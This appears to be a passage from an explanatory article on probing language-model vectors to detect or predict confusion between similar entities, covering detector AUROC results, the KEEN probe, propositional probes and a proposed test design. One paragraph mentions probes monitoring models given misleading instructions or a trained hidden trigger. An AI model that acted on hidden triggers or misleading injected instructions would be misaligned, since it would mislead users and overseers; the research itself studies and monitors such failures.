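Training a model to decline questions also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors. It declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

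These results are only indirect evidence about conflation, because a model can make an associated error without confusing two similar entities. If it gives the wrong birthday for a well-known actor, it may simply have the wrong date. If it gives the wrong father, it might have named the actor's brother. The study didn't check whether the wrong answers were true of someone similar, so we can't treat 0.48 to 0.69 as the range for detecting conflations.

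### Detecting errors between two similar scientists

Scientist QA is a more direct test because every question has a known rival. Hu and colleagues tried several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, both to the full set of questions and to the subset where separate checks showed that the relevant fact about each scientist was available to the model.

| Type of detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, both facts known |
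|---|---|---|
| Three that read the model's internal vectors | 0.569 to 0.657 | 0.573 to 0.730 |
| Three that measure uncertainty | 0.528 to 0.580 | 0.518 to 0.593 |
| A fact-checker that compares both profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The detectors that had no profiles did only somewhat better than chance. The fact-checker did far better, but it had the scientists' full profiles, which contain the deciding fact. Its score shows that the errors are easy to find with good evidence, but not that the fact-checker is a better way to read the model's internal state.

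Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. With little reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, a useful difference. But for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, both averages were about 85%.

A simpler check might work better. It compares the model's choice between the two scientists with its answers to the separate yes/no questions about them. If a model answers that Einstein won the Nobel Prize and Witten didn't, but then picks Einstein as the physicist who never won it, its answers contradict each other. Hu and colleagues suggest checks of this kind as future work, and their published counts are enough to estimate how well such a check would work.

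For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the check would flag 440 of the 2,925 answers, and 424 of those (96%) would be real errors. It would catch 61% of Claude's 699 errors. In most of the errors it would miss, Claude gave the same yes/no answer for both scientists, so the check has nothing to compare.

This needs no access to the model's vectors, but it requires knowing which fact the answer depends on and which similar entity to ask about. In an ordinary conversation, someone would first have to suspect that the model might confuse the two scientists.

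### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe called KEEN that gives each entity a single score. They put the entity's name into the prompt "This document describes [name]" and took the vectors at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. After rescaling and averaging the vectors into one vector $z$, they calculated

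$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1 and training sets the weights $\theta$. The aim is for the score to match the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Their data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and they tested the probe on entities that it hadn't seen in training.

Across six models, the scores correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, so they explained roughly 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between entities. In two models, a version of the probe trained on biographies also predicted how many of a biography's claims would be correct, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77.

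Wikipedia page views had a correlation of at most 0.32 with accuracy on the questions. However, a few entities get far more views than the rest, which can make a simple correlation misleadingly low. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic measure of popularity instead, its correlation for one model's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. The probe was still better in every other comparison.

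A second experiment showed that the probe's score can stay almost the same while a model's answers get worse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia passages about one entity at a time. The model's accuracy on that entity rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and the probe's score rose by 18 points. The model became less accurate about other entities, but the probe's scores for them hardly changed.

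They looked more closely at 85 of these other entities, chosen because accuracy had fallen (from 50% to 24% on average) while the score had not. When the researchers took the vectors at the entity's name from a middle layer and patched them in near the end of the model, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still in the vectors, but later layers were preventing the model from giving them as answers. A probe of this kind could therefore miss some of the damage fine-tuning does to facts about similar entities.

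The score also doesn't show which facts a model lacks. In an example from Gottesman and Geva, a model is right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but the score can't show whether it knows which military academy he attended. The score also doesn't show which other entities the model might confuse with this one. If Slovakia and Slovenia both score 0.6, the model might confuse them with each other, with other countries, or with no particular entity.

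Later work supports this distinction between knowing an entity and answering correctly about it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested a detector that uses the same kind of input as KEEN, the vector at the person's name. It scored 0.91 on unassociated errors but only 0.65 on associated ones. The directions that mark a name as familiar have a similar limit, since a model can recognise both members of a pair and still mix them up.

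One version of the probe converts an entity's vector into scores for words in the vocabulary. In Pythia 12B, "Senator" scored well above average for Chelsea Clinton and Beau Biden, neither of whom was a senator but each of whom had a parent who was. The high scores may only reflect a general link to politics, but they could also reflect a trace of the parent's career in the child's vector. A probe designed to predict confusion would need to tell these two possibilities apart.

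### Recovering facts from the prompt when the answer is wrong

A probe can sometimes recover which fact in a prompt belongs to which entity, even when the model gives a wrong answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes *propositional probes*, which identify what the vectors at each word represent and then link the words into statements. For the prompt "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", one such statement is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

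Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish, though only for a fixed list of relations and possible attributes. They then tested three situations in which models give answers that don't match the prompt: when the prompt contains instructions meant to mislead the model, when someone has trained a hidden trigger into the model, and when the model relies on gender stereotypes. In all three, the statements the probes recovered still matched the prompt.

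The gender stereotype case is the closest to conflation. A model that associates nurses with women might answer that Laura is the nurse when Greg is. If the probe still recovers the correct jobs, the model probably linked each person to the right job and went wrong later, when it used that information.

But a probe that is always right can't predict when the model will be wrong. It would return "Greg, nurse" whether the model was about to answer "Greg" or "Laura". The probe can help detect errors after the model has answered, because a mismatch between the answer and the recovered statement suggests an error. It would probably miss errors in which the model had linked the wrong words, because the vectors would contain the wrong pairing.

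### Why an accurate probe can mislead

An accurate probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to answer the question, as happened with the traits in the prior-entity slot. Even when the model does use the information, a probe's ability to separate two things doesn't mean they affect the model's answers separately.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with four properties of a sentence: its tense, its sentiment, its subject area and whether its verb is active or passive. They generated about 380,000 labelled sentences, ran them through two small models, and trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the resulting vectors. One of their measures calculates how far each feature $i$ is specific to a single property:

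$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s predictive value that concerns property $j$. If the base of the logarithm is the number of properties, $D_i$ is 1 for a feature that predicts only tense and 0 for one that predicts all four properties equally well.

Most of the autoencoder features scored high on this measure. Each probe was also accurate on its own property and no better than chance on the others. But when Mueller and colleagues steered the model with a feature for one property, other properties of the output often changed too. Features that look separate by these measures can therefore affect the same parts of a model's behaviour.

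The study didn't include entities, but the same problem could arise with them. Suppose a model represents Einstein as $(5, 0, 1)$ and Witten as $(0, 5, 0.8)$. A probe can easily use the first two numbers to tell them apart. But if the part of the model that recalls prizes uses only the third number, it gets almost the same input for both scientists. If the vectors were instead $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$, they would be much closer together overall, but that part of the model could distinguish them much more easily.

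Probe accuracy can also look better than it is if the baseline is too low, as Tang and colleagues warn in their study of objects in seven boxes. If the objects are spread evenly, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is right 6 times out of 7, or 86% of the time, without using the vectors. The probes that were nearly 90% accurate at predicting what was in one box may therefore be less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. The same problem would arise with confusable entities, because most pairs are never confused and a probe could reach very high accuracy by always predicting "no confusion."

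### Does distance between vectors predict confusion?

One would expect a model to confuse entities whose vectors are close together. Four studies test related ideas, but none compares the distance between two entities' vectors with how often the model attributes one entity's facts to the other.

*DirectProbe* (2021) found such a link for grammatical labels. The researchers measured distances between groups of vectors in BERT, an older language model. In one task, 97.17% of a classifier's mistakes were between labels in the closest of three distance ranges. That figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, because the ranges can contain different numbers of pairs. More importantly, the mistakes came from a classifier the researchers trained on the vectors, not from the model's own answers. Such a classifier will have trouble separating vectors that are close together, but the rest of the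 model may be able to distinguish them.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts that state a false fact, so the model has to choose between the answer in the prompt and the true one in its memory. The researchers sorted 10,000 prompts into ten groups by how similar the vectors for the two answers were. The more similar the answers, the more often the model gave the true one. Similar answers can therefore be harder to keep apart, but the paper tested a conflict between a prompt and a stored fact, not between two entities.

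Closeness can also be measured outside the model, by counting the links between two items in a *knowledge graph*, a network of known facts. *KG-FPQ* (2024) tested models on questions that assume something false, created by replacing the correct item in a fact with another one. Most models were more likely to accept the false assumption when the replacement was closer to the subject in the graph. This suggests that related items make more convincing wrong answers. But a closely linked item, such as a painter's teacher, need not be similar to the subject.

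Sakata and colleagues came closest to testing pairs of entities. In their patching experiment, the wrong option was always the entity with the nearest vector, such as Nissan for Tesla. Llama 2 13B still usually chose correctly, so it could often distinguish even very close neighbours.

Every wrong option was a near neighbour, so the experiment can't show whether more distant ones would have caused fewer errors. The separation score, which correlates weakly with accuracy, measures how well an entity is separated from all the others, not how far it is from a particular rival. The fitted line suggests that accuracy is about 15 points higher when this score is 0.5 higher, but individual entities vary widely around the line. The experiment also tests whether a model can identify an entity, and a model that can do so could still mix up a fact about it.

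Scientist QA has a similar limitation. It pairs only scientists who are extremely alike, and Hu and colleagues don't report whether error rates rose with similarity among those pairs. The similarity scores also came from the scientists' profiles, not from the vectors of the models that answered the questions.

### How to test whether probes can predict confusion

A fair test would choose the pairs and make the predictions before looking at any wrong answers. It would need an open model, so that researchers can read its vectors, and facts with only one correct answer, such as a scientist's doctoral adviser. For each entity $A$ and possible rival $B$, they could calculate three kinds of similarity:

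- the overall similarity of the vectors at the ends of the two names
- the similarity of the two keys in the layers that help to recall the fact
- the similarity in only those directions that matter for the question, for instance after multiplying the vectors by the matrix $W$ from the linear formula for that relation.

Gradient similarity would be another candidate, although it needs the correct answers as well as the names.

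The test would then count how often the model gives $B$'s fact when asked about $A$. Some wrong answers are common whatever the question, as with players' birthplaces in big cities, so the count needs a comparison:

$$E(A \to B) = P(b \mid A) - P(b \mid A')$$

Here $b$ is the fact about $B$, and $A'$ is another entity that resembles $A$ in other ways but has a vector far from $B$'s. If the model answers $b$ to 6% of questions about $A$ and 5% of those about $A'$, the excess is only 1 percentage point. $E(A \to B)$ and $E(B \to A)$ should stay separate, because interference may occur in only one direction. Errors may be rare in strong models, so researchers could also use the probability that the model assigns to $b$ even when it answers correctly.

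A link between similarity and confusion could have several other causes, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The two names share words or tokens. | Choose $A$ and $A'$ with names equally similar to $B$'s. |
| The model knows little about $A$. | Match $A$ and $A'$ on frequency in the training data and on the model's accuracy about them. |
| The entities have many attributes in common. | Match the number of attributes that $A$ and $A'$ share with $B$. |
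| $A$ and $B$ have the same correct answer. | Leave out that question for the pair. |

Exact matches won't exist for every pair, so the analysis could also adjust for the remaining differences with a regression:

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{vectors} + \beta_2\,\text{names} + \beta_3\,\text{frequency} + \beta_4\,\text{attributes}$$

$p_{AB}$ is the probability that the model gives $B$'s fact for $A$, and the terms on the right measure the two entities' similarity or frequency. Comparing predictions with and without the vector term is important because, if names and Wikipedia profiles predict confusion just as well without it, there is little reason to look inside the model.

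The researchers should then test the method on relations they didn't use to fit it. A method fitted to birthplaces and employers might have learned which cities and companies a model tends to name, but that wouldn't help it with doctoral advisers. The test pairs should also contain only new entities. Otherwise, the method could do well by learning that the model often makes mistakes about a particular person, without learning anything about rivals.

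AUROC alone would make a probe look too good, because there are so many pairs. Suppose a model confuses 1 in 10,000 of the 41 million possible pairs of scientists, and a probe finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would correctly flag about 3,700 pairs and wrongly flag about 413,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged pairs would be real confusions. A better measure would be how many of the probe's 100 or 1,000 most confident predictions are real confusions.

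Finally, a causal check would test whether the similarity itself produces the errors. In cases where the model wrongly gives $B$'s fact for $A$, researchers could move $A$'s vector slightly away from $B$'s:

$$s_A \leftarrow s_A - \alpha\,(s_B - s_A)$$

If the similarity caused the error, this move should restore the right answer more often than an equally large move away from a matched entity that the model doesn't confuse with $A$. The researchers would also have to check the model's other answers about $A$, because Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that a change aimed at one property can easily affect others. A move that fixed the confused fact but broke many correct ones wouldn't show that the two vectors had been too close in the directions that matter for that fact.
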